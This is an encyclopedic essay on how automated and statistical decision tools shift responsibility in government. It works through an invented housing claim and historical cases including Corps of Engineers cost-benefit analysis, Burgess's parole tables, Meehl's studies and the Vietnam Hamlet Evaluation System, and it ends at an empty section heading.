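# Automated government decisions and the shifting of responsibility to algorithms

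## What a government hands over when it automates a decision

Automated government decision-making is the use of formulas, computer programs or artificial intelligence (AI) to decide questions that public officials would otherwise settle by their own judgement, such as who receives a benefit, who owes the state money, which prisoner is released early, or whether an enemy attack is under way. The practice is older than computers, since a clerk can add up points on a printed table. Large government departments began using computers in the 1950s. *Rethinking AI for Good Governance* (Margetts, 2022) reports that by 2020, 45 percent of the US federal agencies in one study had experimented with AI.

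Critics suspect that officials like automated systems because they can blame the machine. Defenders answer that applying one rule to everybody is quicker and fairer than making decisions that depend on an official's mood. Both camps tend to call quite different things "automated". In the strict sense, an automated decision is one with legal or material effect that a system makes without a person judging the individual case. Decision support is a score, ranking or recommendation that an official should weigh before deciding.

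### One claim, four arrangements

Joan Dale, an invented applicant, stocks shelves in a supermarket and applies for a housing allowance. Under the limit set by Parliament, a household qualifies if its income averaged less than 1,500 a month over the last three months. Her payslips average 1,540. But one of them includes 600 in back pay that the supermarket had owed her since the previous year, and without it her average is 1,340. She has a letter from the payroll office explaining the back pay.

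In the oldest arrangement, an official with discretion handles the claim. Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in a particular case. Here it comes from a clause that lets officials disregard income that gives a misleading picture of a household's means. Parliament chose both the rule and this exception. Mrs Dale supplies the facts, including the letter. The official can grant or refuse the claim, and a supervisor or a tribunal can reverse his decision. If an auditor later asks why the agency paid someone over the limit, a named official has a file and a reason. But a colleague may read the same letter and refuse, perhaps out of a dislike that he would never write down.

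The agency now gives the official a program that estimates how likely each claim is to end in an overpayment. Analysts fitted it to several years of old claims and chose what to count as an overpayment and where "high risk" begins, so part of the rule now comes from people Parliament never named. The facts now come from thousands of strangers whose claims resembled Mrs Dale's, as well as from her. Her score is 65 out of 100, and it is hard to say what the official should make of it. Margetts, writing about scores for children at risk of abuse, points out that even a 95 percent risk leaves a chance that nothing will happen, and she calls the meaning of 65 percent for an individual highly ambiguous. The official can still grant the allowance, and he still answers for the outcome. But if he pays and the claim goes wrong, the file will show that he disregarded a warning, while few people will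 blame him for a refusal that the score supported.

Now suppose the official loses the override, the power of a person to replace a system's output with a different decision. The program computes 1,540, compares it with 1,500 and displays a refusal. The official checks that the figures on the screen match the payslips and signs. He can correct a mistyped digit, but he cannot disregard the back pay, because the people who wrote the program's specification left out Parliament's exception or made it too narrow to cover Mrs Dale. Those people have in effect chosen the rule, and short of an appeal, only they or their managers can change the result. This is already an automated decision, although Mrs Dale is sitting across a desk from a person. The official's name is on the refusal, and the only honest explanation he can give her is that the program produced it.

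Finally, the agency can do without the official. The program takes Mrs Dale's earnings straight from the tax office, using a figure her employer supplied for another purpose, and sends the refusal overnight. A post on the Blog of the APA (2023) explains that a computer can process only the kinds of data it has inputs for. The program has no input for the letter from the payroll office, so the letter cannot affect the decision. Someone at the agency may still have the power to reopen the claim if Mrs Dale appeals, and the head of the agency is in principle responsible for the decision, as he is for everything else the agency does.

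Forms did some of this narrowing long before software. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, groups bureaucracies with markets and machines because all three reduce reality to narrow inputs, such as the entries on a form. A clerk using a strict paper form with no space for remarks would have treated Mrs Dale much as the program does.

Real systems also fall between the four arrangements. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites a ten-level engineering scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. An agency can drift along that scale without changing its rules. For example, an official who must clear sixty claims by five o'clock, and write a page of reasons whenever he departs from the score, has little practical ability to override it, even though the rules allow him to.

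People still exercise choice when a decision is automated, but the choice moves from the official who meets Mrs Dale to analysts, contractors and managers who do not, and who make it once for all applicants before she applies. Santoro (2026), in the opinion article *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes this as discretion moving "upstream" into the design of the system. He argues that a reviewer at the end of the process, the "human in the loop", may approve outputs without seeing the assumptions and weightings behind them. That seems right about the official who signs off Mrs Dale's case and sees only a figure and a refusal, but it is less obviously right about a reviewer who has time, the full file and real power to reject the system's output.

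### Who answers for the refusal

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain and justify a decision to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences. This definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, in which the consequences need not be formal penalties. Having to give the explanation in front of television cameras can count.

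Openness alone does not meet this definition. The housing agency could publish every line of its program, and Mrs Dale would be no nearer to accountability unless some forum could summon a person to explain the missing exception. Paying her compensation would not be enough either, because that is a matter of liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often conflate liability with accountability and so lose sight of answerability. An accountability gap exists where a decision causes harm and nobody can be made to answer for it in practice.

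One source of such gaps is older than computing. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a small part to an outcome and it is difficult to assign responsibility to any of them. The refusal of Mrs Dale's claim involves legislators, a specification writer, a software firm, the tax office, a payroll clerk and whoever signed off the project. Braham and van Hees distinguish a "responsibility void", in which nobody involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The refusal looks more like fragmentation, because the specification writer is responsible for the missing exception and the manager for launching the program without testing it on claims with back pay.

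Thompson thinks individuals can still be responsible for outcomes that many people helped to produce. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017) he applies the ordinary test, which holds a person responsible if his act or omission helped to cause the outcome and he did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because it would clear every official in turn. Ignorance excuses only those who could not reasonably have known, so a manager can be responsible for a mistaken refusal he did not foresee if mistakes of that kind were probable. "I had no choice" usually means that all the choices were unpleasant. Thompson concedes that in a large failure the harm can exceed the sum of the individual faults, however many an inquiry finds. He therefore proposes appointing people in advance to monitor the organisation's structure and get it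 changed, so that a later inquiry knows whom to ask, though he admits the irony that this involves still more people.

Computers bring difficulties of their own. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in 1996, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, revisit them for systems that learn from data:

- Many hands multiply, because programs contain modules from other firms and now whole models that somebody else trained.
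- "Bugs" pass for a fact of nature. With a statistical model the excuse becomes more plausible: if a developer promised 94 percent accuracy, he can describe any particular error as one of the expected six in a hundred.
- The computer serves as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared blaming it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death and intends nothing.
- Software firms keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them, often in the terms of service.

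Some philosophers go further and claim that for certain machine decisions no person is fairly to blame at all, which is called a responsibility gap. The argument can use Thompson's own tests. Suppose that the housing program learns its rule from data, and that neither its makers nor the agency could have predicted how it would treat a claim like Mrs Dale's. Then everyone involved can honestly plead ignorance. Better institutions could close an accountability gap, which is an institutional failure, but a responsibility gap, if there are any, would remain under even the best institutions, because nobody would deserve the blame they assigned. The obvious reply, again Thompson's, is that people who release a system knowing that it will err in ways they cannot predict have foreseen the kind of mistake, if not the instance. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how unusual the error was and how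 much testing was possible, and the dispute is sharpest over autonomous weapons. Even if nobody is to blame, people may still want a culprit. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people who see harm look for a wrongdoer to punish, find only a machine, and may then punish the wrong person.

The person blamed when an automated system fails is often whoever was closest to it. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which responsibility falls on a human who had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the human takes the blame and the system keeps its reputation. Her leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was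 draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator. Operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error. A presidential commission found systemic faults, but it too wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the story left out the control room's designers, the managers who skimped on maintenance and the lax regulators. The accident is also a problem for anyone who trusts human overrides, because the automatic system had started the pumps and the operators stopped them.

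Automation bias, the opposite failing, is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. An official who has the payroll letter in his hand and still refuses Mrs Dale because of her score may be showing this bias. Feier and colleagues cite evidence that people trust machines too much even when lives are at stake, but also evidence that people sometimes prefer a human after watching an algorithm do better. An agency therefore cannot assume that a reviewer will catch the program's errors or leave its correct results alone.

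### Why officials delegate

Blame avoidance is arranging a decision so that its author is less likely to be held responsible if it turns out badly. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that avoiding blame motivates politicians more than claiming credit does, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. The strategies he listed include scapegoating and passing the buck. Christopher Hood, whom Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) quote, divides the people involved into "blame makers" and "blame takers". A computer is a convenient blame taker, and laboratory experiments have begun to measure how much using one reduces the blame placed on human decision-makers.

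Officials have other reasons to automate. One is speed, which matters to a tenant with rent due on Friday and matters most in launch on warning, the firing of nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack before any warhead has landed. Another is cost. At twenty minutes each, 200,000 housing claims take about 67,000 hours, a year's work for some forty people. Full automation is also often the best solution for tasks that need no flexibility and seldom go wrong, according to research cited in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. Adding up payslips is such a task, but deciding whether back pay misrepresents a household's means needs flexibility.

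Consistency means that Mrs Dale's result does not depend on which official handles her claim. This is valuable, though a program can be consistently wrong. Suppose that officials misjudge eight claims in a hundred and the program misjudges five. The program is more accurate on average, but if all five errors fall on people with back pay, an identifiable group bears the whole burden of the improvement. The post on the Blog of the APA adds that programs built on past human decisions often reproduce the biases in them, whatever the seller promises.

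A fixed rule also lets a government make a credible commitment, a promise that others can believe because the government has given up the means to break it. If landlords know that every household under the limit will receive the allowance and that no official can withhold it, they can rely on it when they sign leases. A fixed rule also protects officials from political pressure. When a councillor asks for a favour for a donor's relative, the official can truthfully say that he has no power to help.

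Speed, cost, consistency, accuracy and credible commitment are public reasons for automating. An official could state them openly to Mrs Dale, because they concern how well the agency serves the people who use it and pay for it. Protection from blame is a private reason, because it serves the official. Margetts says social services departments are "terrified" of being held responsible for the next notorious child abuse case, and expects them to want scores for individual children. Protection from pressure is a public reason when the caller wants a favour and a private one when the caller has a grievance. Some protection from blame could also serve the public. A social worker who expects ruin after one wrong guess may take far too many children from their parents, and a tool that spares him unfair blame could help him decide better.

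The same feature of a system can serve both consistency and the wish to avoid blame. An official who cannot override the program can refuse the donor's nephew, but he must also refuse Mrs Dale and can tell her that he has no choice. A minister who praises the program's consistency may mean it and still be glad that the complaints go elsewhere. The software is therefore poor evidence of why anyone bought it. Better evidence comes from choices that would hinder one purpose more than the other, such as whether the agency named a person to answer for the rule and gave an appeals officer the power to depart from it. Both steps are usually compatible with consistent decisions, but an agency that wants to avoid blame has a reason not to take them. Even then, an agency may have left the post unfilled to save money, or because nobody thought of it.

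## Statistics and fixed rules as protection for officials, 1920s to 1950s

Officials learned to answer their critics with calculations long before agencies owned computers. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that quantitative rules appeal most to officials in a weak position, who have no mandate from voters and whom outsiders suspect of acting arbitrarily. Such officials are safer following a rule of calculation than simply giving their opinion, as a trusted agency can, because the rule leaves less personal judgement for anyone to attack.

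### The Corps of Engineers

Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans and builds dams, levees and harbours. His chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* says that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need to standardise its methods. Then its work grew. According to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), Congress told the Corps in 1927 to study every major river basin in the country, and the Flood Control Act of 1936 made formal cost-benefit analysis compulsory. Engineers had to add up a project's expected gains and costs in money, and the gains had to be larger. Porter called the act an attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits", presumably meaning that members voted for one another's dams.

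Around 1940, electric utilities and railroads, powerful interests that stood to lose business to federal dams and waterways, began attacking the engineers' figures. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a critical essay, explains that the engineers could not just invoke their expertise, because much of it was craft knowledge that was hard to communicate, and because American politicians and rival agencies could challenge it more easily than their counterparts in France or Britain could. The numbers protected the engineers from charges of favoritism. When a hostile witness asked why one valley should have a dam and the next should not, they could show that both had gone through the same calculation.

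The calculation still left engineers plenty of room for judgement, but they now exercised it in choosing which categories to count, where few outsiders would look for it. Suppose a dam would cost 10 million dollars and prevent 9.4 million in flood damage, so that it fails the test. If the engineers may also count 900,000 dollars' worth of pleasure boating, the ratio of benefits to costs rises to 1.03 and the dam passes. The blog Surfing Complexity (2024), reviewing Porter's book, describes conflicts of this kind over what to count and how, and says that assessments changed with the politics.

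The best evidence for Porter's thesis is the timing, because the same agency doing the same work standardised its methods as its authority weakened. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, adds that engineers practised the method before economists took it up, so officials did not borrow it from academic theory. But an agency with hundreds of projects to rank would have wanted a common measure even if everybody had trusted it, and the National Academies' account mentions the need for discipline in a growing programme. Both motives probably played a part. The older, more trusting style was not obviously better for the public either. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* contrasts American regulation with the closed, informal British kind, and blames official complacency in Britain for the "mad cow" epidemic, during which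 the government had failed to create a database of affected herds.

The Corps still uses the method. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed eight of the Corps's flood studies and found that the Corps typically recommended the plan with the greatest net benefit, though Corps guidance let it rely on other analyses in certain cases.

### Burgess's parole table

Parole boards had to predict which prisoners would behave if released early, and they mostly guessed. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, wrote that Minnesota paroled about a third of its inmates based on "common sense judgments", as other states did.

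The sociologist Ernest Burgess offered Illinois an alternative in 1928. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, describes how it worked. Burgess took the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and sorted them by 21 factors, among them the type of offence, the number of associates and nationality. Within each factor he looked for categories of men who had violated parole less often than the average parolee. A man got one point for each such category he belonged to, and his score was the number of points. Burgess then counted how many men at each score had violated parole. His table covers 1,000 men from the prison at Joliet:

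| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

The overall parole violation rate in the table is 28.5 percent. Frank Mazur, an invented prisoner, had a steady job before his arrest, so he gets a point if men with steady jobs had a lower rate than that. He has no earlier convictions, so he gets another if first offenders also did better than average. He gets no point for his offence, because men who committed it did worse. After all 21 factors he has 12 points, which gives the board a risk of about 15 percent. One of those points might have been for nationality, because men of his nationality had a violation rate of 28 percent. If their rate had been 29 percent, he would have had 11 points and a risk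 of nearly 23 percent, even though his own conduct was the same. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026) places Burgess's work in the history of eugenic thinking about crime.

Critics objected at once that the scores counted a trivial factor as much as an important one. But when Vold tried weighted and unweighted scores on 1,192 Minnesota cases, he found that both ranked the men in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.92.

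Burgess also compared his score with the opinions of prison psychiatrists. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives figures for two of them. Of the men they expected to succeed, 85 and 80 percent did, and of those they expected to fail, 30 and 51 percent failed. With a cut-off at ten points, Burgess was right about 86 percent of the expected successes and 51 percent of the expected failures, and he made a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, instead count three psychiatrists and say they were slightly better than the score at predicting success. They also say that Burgess used expert opinion to decide which factors were favourable, whereas Schuessler says he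 used the violation rates. If Schuessler is right, Burgess tested the score on the same men whose records he had used to build it, which would make it look more accurate than it was.

Even taken at face value, the score improved predictions only modestly. A board that predicted success for all 1,000 men would have been wrong 285 times. With Burgess's cut-off at ten points it would have been wrong 278 times, and with the best cut-off the table allows, at seven points, 243 times. Later tables did about as well. Schuessler reports a review of 22 of them, which found that they reduced errors by an average of only 16 percent because most prisoners scored near the middle, where the risk was close to average.

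Burgess argued for the score on public grounds. Recht says he wanted a more liberal parole system and thought the method fairer and less political than the alternative. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936), Burgess also presented it as a safeguard for the public. The score could protect a parole board as well. If a man with 16 points robbed a bank, the board could reply that only one in 68 such men had violated parole. Yet by 1955 Illinois was still the only state that kept such tables up to date and used them in choosing whom to parole. Schuessler attributes this to a mixture of political, legal, economic and ideological circumstances. The limited use of the tables is awkward for Porter's thesis, since parole boards elsewhere were surely open to criticism too. Perhaps some of them saw that a score on file would also expose them to criticism whenever they released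 a man with a poor one.

### Meehl's case for the formula

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made the strongest early argument for delegating such decisions in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether an expert who weighs a set of facts about a person in his head predicts better than a clerk who combines the same facts by a fixed formula. He called the expert's method clinical, but the term covers parole boards and deans of admissions as well as doctors.

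One of the studies Meehl reviewed, by Theodore Sarbin, compared counsellors' predictions of college freshmen's grades with those of a formula. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, records that there were 162 students and that a clerk could make the statistical predictions. The formula used two numbers, the student's high school record and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about matters such as hobbies and siblings, and an interview. They predicted the women's grades about as well as the formula did and the men's grades worse.

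Another study tested predictions of which schizophrenic patients would improve after electroshock therapy. A 30-item scale correctly identified 90 percent of the patients who went into remission and 85 percent of those who did not improve. The figures for the hospital's psychiatrists were 52 and 49 percent. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient, so the experts evidently noticed useful things but combined them badly. The study therefore supports having people make the observations and using a formula to combine them.

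By 1954 about 20 studies had compared experts' predictions with a formula's. Grove and Meehl say that the formula did as well as the experts or better in every one, after a correction to one study that Meehl had first scored for the clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a larger review, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10 percent more accurate on average. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. A clear win meant a gap about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and neither training nor experience helped the experts much. In most studies the experts had more information than the formula used.

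Nearly half the studies were ties in accuracy, so the formula's advantage is easy to exaggerate, but a tie still favours the cheaper method. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost taxpayers at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. A prisoner also has a claim to the more accurate method, since a needless refusal keeps him in prison for extra months or years. An official who prefers his own judgement despite this evidence should give the people he judges a better reason than professional pride.

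### What the comparison takes for granted

Recht accepts the evidence but argues that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee the result. Everyone must predict one of a few possible outcomes from a fixed set of facts, and is judged only on average performance. In Burgess's table, for example, 110 men had 11 points, and 22.7 percent of them violated parole. A forecaster gives all of them the same probability *p* of violating, and his penalty for each man is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, counting a violation as 1 and a success as 0. The average penalty is 0.227 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.773 × *p*², which is smallest when *p* is 0.227. The best forecast is therefore the group's rate, and a table of past rates is the natural way to estimate it. An expert can improve on this only if he knows something that distinguishes one 11-point man from another.

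The argument holds only if the future resembles the past, and parole outcomes soon changed. When a researcher checked a 1938 Illinois table against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, the actual violation rates were on average about 13 percent lower than predicted. A board that relied on the table would have kept men in prison because of risks that no longer existed. Lloyd Ohlin confirmed the problem with data on 8,013 parolees and devised a way to correct the table from the latest results, which works only if someone makes the correction every year.

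Testing a prediction also requires observing the outcome. Burgess's records covered only men the board had released, so they held no direct evidence about the men it had refused. Risk scores in modern courts have the same problem. Meehl's evidence does not support the Corps of Engineers' cost-benefit ratios, because nobody can observe the same valley with and without a dam to check the ratio. Systems analysis, which applied cost-benefit reasoning to war planning and city government, had the same weakness.

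Finally, people must agree on what they want. If Illinois had released only the men with ten points or more, it would have prevented 202 of the 285 violations, some of them minor, but it would also have held 195 men who would have kept their parole. Whether that is justified depends on how much one values a year of a harmless man's liberty, which the table does not measure. A board that says it "followed the score" has still made that judgment or left it to whoever set the cut-off.

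### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the classic argument for overriding a formula. In his example, a sociologist's formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. It would be foolish to keep the 84 percent estimate. The formula omits broken legs because they are rare, but there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they may affect a good number of cases.

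Grove and Meehl reply that experts see "broken legs", or exceptions to the formula, where there are none. Suppose a formula gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, and an expert departs from it in 100 cases. If the expert is right in 60 of those, the formula was right in the other 40, so the expert gets 720 right overall. But in the studies experts do no better than the formula, so they must be wrong at least as often as they are right when they depart from it. People remember the cases in which they would have corrected the formula but forget those in which they would have introduced a mistake.

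This is a good argument against casual overrides, but it does not show that every kind of override fails. Grove and Meehl concede that many disagreements in the studies were probably not deliberate overrides, since an expert may just have weighed the same facts inconsistently. Overriding the formula for a real broken leg could have been worthwhile even if these ordinary errors hid the benefit. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated deliberate overrides from inconsistent judgment. They advised allowing overrides but setting a high threshold. The professor's case is clear, they said, because anyone can verify the cast and nobody doubts how it will affect his evening plans. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has changed meets neither condition.

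Mrs Dale's letter from the payroll office meets both. The housing agency can confirm the back pay with one telephone call and calculate its effect on her average by subtraction. Parliament's exception depends on whether the figure misrepresents her current means, not on a forecast of her behaviour. Meehl's evidence justifies distrusting an official's hunches about who will be overpaid, but it doesn't justify stopping him from reading the letter.

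## Systems analysis in Vietnam and New York, 1950 to 1976

Systems analysis compared weapons in much the same way that cost-benefit analysis had compared dams. It developed at RAND, a research organisation in California that began as an Air Force project after the Second World War. An analyst states an objective, lists the ways of reaching it, chooses a measure of success, and works out how much each option would achieve for the same money. Suppose the objective is to destroy enemy airfields. If a billion dollars' worth of bombers could destroy 40 and a billion dollars' worth of missiles could destroy 55, the missiles are the better buy, even if the Air Force prefers bombers.

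The result of a systems analysis depends heavily on what the analyst counts. In 1950 a RAND team under the mathematician Edwin Paxson compared a vast number of bomber designs and recommended a cheap turboprop, although the Air Force wanted fast jets. The pilots noticed that the team had counted the price of lost aircraft but put no value on the lives of lost crews.

Robert McNamara, who had taught at Harvard Business School and run the Ford Motor Company, took the method to the Pentagon when he became Secretary of Defense in 1961. *Computers, Electronic Data, and the Vietnam War* (Harrison, 1988) describes the systems analysis office he set up under Alain Enthoven and a new budgeting system that required statistical evidence for decisions. Cost comparisons would have appealed to a civilian dealing with an Army, Navy and Air Force that each wanted their own weapons. A general could dismiss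 McNamara's opinion by citing thirty years in uniform, but to reject a cost comparison he had to find the mistake in it or produce a better one. Porter's engineers had used numbers to hold off outsiders, whereas McNamara was an outsider who used them to question the experts.

This was a respectable public reason for calculating, since voters can remove a president who appoints a bad defence secretary but not a general. Many officers still resented the calculations. Harrison says they tolerated statistics in the yearly budget fight but thought it madness to direct military operations by them, because they saw war as an art.

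### Grading twelve thousand hamlets

Systems analysis was harder to apply to South Vietnam than to the budget. The United States was helping the South Vietnamese government fight communist guerrillas, the Viet Cong, and there was no front line to plot on a map. Officials spoke of "pacification", but Young (2017) notes in *Computing War Narratives* that Americans never agreed whether this meant controlling the villagers or winning their loyalty. Belcher adds in *Sensing, Territory, Population* that written reports from the countryside could run to hundreds of pages, that few people read them, and that observers gave very different accounts.

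In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a system that would measure progress. The agency proposed one within the week, and he approved it immediately. Three people then designed and programmed the Hamlet Evaluation System in two weeks. A hamlet is a part of a village and could be anything from a few houses among rice fields to a whole urban district. The first file listed 11,355 hamlets, and the number later passed 12,000.

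US district advisers did the grading. Most were army officers, and they worked alongside the South Vietnamese official in charge of each district. Every month an adviser filled in a worksheet for every hamlet in his district, grading 18 indicators in six groups from A, the best, to E. For economic improvement programmes, for example, E meant that there were none, C that basic programmes were under way and people were interested, and A that most programmes were well advanced and popular. The back of the sheet had boxes for problems such as corruption and bad roads. The worksheets went to the provincial advisers and then to Saigon, where operators punched one card for each hamlet.

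The computer averaged the 18 grades into one. Officials classed people as "relatively secure" if they lived in towns or in hamlets graded A, B or C, and then calculated the percentage of the national population that was in this group.

Here is how it would have worked for Xom Dua, an invented hamlet of 900 people, counting an A as five points and an E as one:

| Group of indicators | Grades | Points |
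|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong military activity | D, C, D | 7 |
| Viet Cong political activity | D, D, C | 7 |
| Government security forces | D, C, D | 7 |
| Administration and politics | C, B, C | 10 |
| Health, education and welfare | B, A, B | 13 |
| Economic development | B, B, B | 12 |

The total is 56, and 56 divided by 18 is 3.1, which makes Xom Dua a C. All 900 inhabitants therefore count as relatively secure. But the nine security indicators alone average 2.3, which is a D. The hamlet gets its C because it has a good school, a clinic and some farming projects, which do little to protect its chief from guerrillas at night. Whoever weighted the 18 indicators equally was deciding how much schooling makes up for how much danger, and people who quoted the national percentage could not see that decision in the figure.

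### What the advisers had reason to report

The Army soon hired a contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation, to check the grades. Its staff and Vietnamese interviewers went into the field in August 1967. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) compared the advisers' grades for 106 hamlets with interviews of 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials. On security, the advisers agreed reasonably well with the hamlet chiefs, with a correlation of 0.53. Across all the indicators, the correlation was 0.35 with the chiefs and only 0.07 with the villagers. An adviser's grade was within one letter of the villagers' in 69 percent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67 percent.

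These figures probably make the advisers look worse than they were. The interviewers could not safely enter the worst hamlets, so the comparison left out the cases on which everyone would have agreed. The villagers could comment on fewer than half the topics on the worksheet, and they may have been careful about what they told strangers from Saigon. Still, the advisers often knew less about the hamlets than their letter grades implied. A third visited fewer than 60 percent of the hamlets they graded. More than half spoke no Vietnamese. Three quarters named the district chief as a source, who had an obvious interest in good grades for his own district.

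The advisers also had an interest in the grades they gave. Harrison reports that many officers imagined McNamara keeping a report card on them that would determine promotions and dismissals. Pool and colleagues concluded that advisers were not inflating their grades, because the grades did not rise during an adviser's tour of duty. But this test would not have detected an adviser who graded too high throughout his tour, and the same audit found the advisers more optimistic overall than the other sources. Their grades were more than one letter above those of the audit's own analysts in 7 of 28 districts, and more than one letter below in only one.

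Pool and colleagues argued that if every adviser rates hamlets half a grade too high every month, the national percentage is too high but its rises and falls are still real. This is true as long as the pressure on advisers stays the same, but it changed. Young describes senior officials setting targets for better grades. He also tells of an adviser who said, "It may be a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet." The adviser had downgraded four hamlets, received a barrage of cables from Saigon demanding an explanation, and spent the next couple of weeks justifying himself. His complaint appears in a 1969 inquiry by John Tunney, a member of Congress.

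None of this required anyone to lie, because an adviser who was unsure whether a hamlet was a C or a D would remember which grade brought the cables. General Creighton Abrams evidently saw the danger. In a 1968 meeting he remarked that under the pressure of targets some people had leaned over backwards to see the better side of things. In 1972 a review committee was still asking why long-standing enemy strongholds had suddenly received better grades.

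The Tet Offensive was an early test of the figures, and the most famous one. At the end of 1967 the system rated about 67 percent of the population "relatively secure". On 30 and 31 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam, including Saigon. The figure fell to about 60 percent in February, then rose to roughly three quarters by December. The advisers did, then, report bad news when it was bad enough. But their worksheets covered conditions in each hamlet over the past month and had no entry for what the enemy was preparing to do in the cities, whose residents counted as secure. Americans who had heard that two thirds of the country was safe could hardly have guessed these limits from the percentage.

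### Bayes's rule and the bombing

The critical studies of 1968 led the government to hire consultants to revise the system, and the new version came into full use in 1970. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the revised system from the original data tapes and manuals. Advisers now answered 169 factual questions, some monthly and some quarterly, and the computer worked out the grades that advisers had previously assigned.

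Most of the questions belonged to one of 19 groups, called submodels. For each group the computer began by treating all five grades as equally likely. It then applied Bayes's rule, which revises the probability of each grade according to how well that grade would explain the answers. Suppose that a group has only two questions, and that the adviser has reported guerrilla fire on Xom Dua this month but also that the hamlet chief still sleeps at home. With invented probabilities, the calculation runs like this:

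| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of guerrilla fire in a hamlet of this grade | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Chance that the chief sleeps at home | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The two multiplied | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Resulting probability of the grade | 13% | 20% | 29% | 26% | 12% |

The last row is the third row divided by its total, 0.69. Weighting the five grades by these probabilities, again with five points for an A and one for an E, gives a score of 2.97, which the computer rounds to 3, a C. If the calculation had left out the chief's sleeping habits, the score would have been 2.14, a D.

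The computer then combined the rounded scores of the 19 groups, two or three at a time, until a single grade for the hamlet remained. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. Dell and Querubin give the example of a hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49. These round to 5 and 4, which average 4.5, and the hamlet receives a B. If the second score had been 4.50, both would have rounded to 5 and the hamlet would have received an A.

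The revision left the adviser much less room for wishful grading, since the answer to a factual question is harder to shade than a general impression. The probabilities still depended on judgement. For one submodel, the designers surveyed military officers for their estimates. The replies varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest. An adviser in the field could not challenge those averages, and the people who used the grades had little reason to know they existed.

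Some of the users planned air strikes, and declassified Air Force histories list hamlet security among the factors they considered each week, along with the position of friendly troops and enemy movements. The printed report gave them only the final grade, so they could not tell a hamlet that had just missed a B from one that had scored far below it. Dell and Querubin compared previously similar hamlets just above and just below the rounding thresholds, and found that those just below were significantly more likely to be bombed in the following months. They found no such difference during a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them out.

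The bombing also reduced security. Going from no strikes to the average number raised the chance that a village had a local guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 38 percent. This worsened the village's grade in the next quarter and made further bombing more likely. Officers still chose the targets, so the grade was decision support in the terms of the housing example, though much about how they chose remains secret. Yet some villages suffered air strikes because of a difference in the second decimal place of their scores, which officers could not have weighed since the computer never printed it.

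### The case for the data

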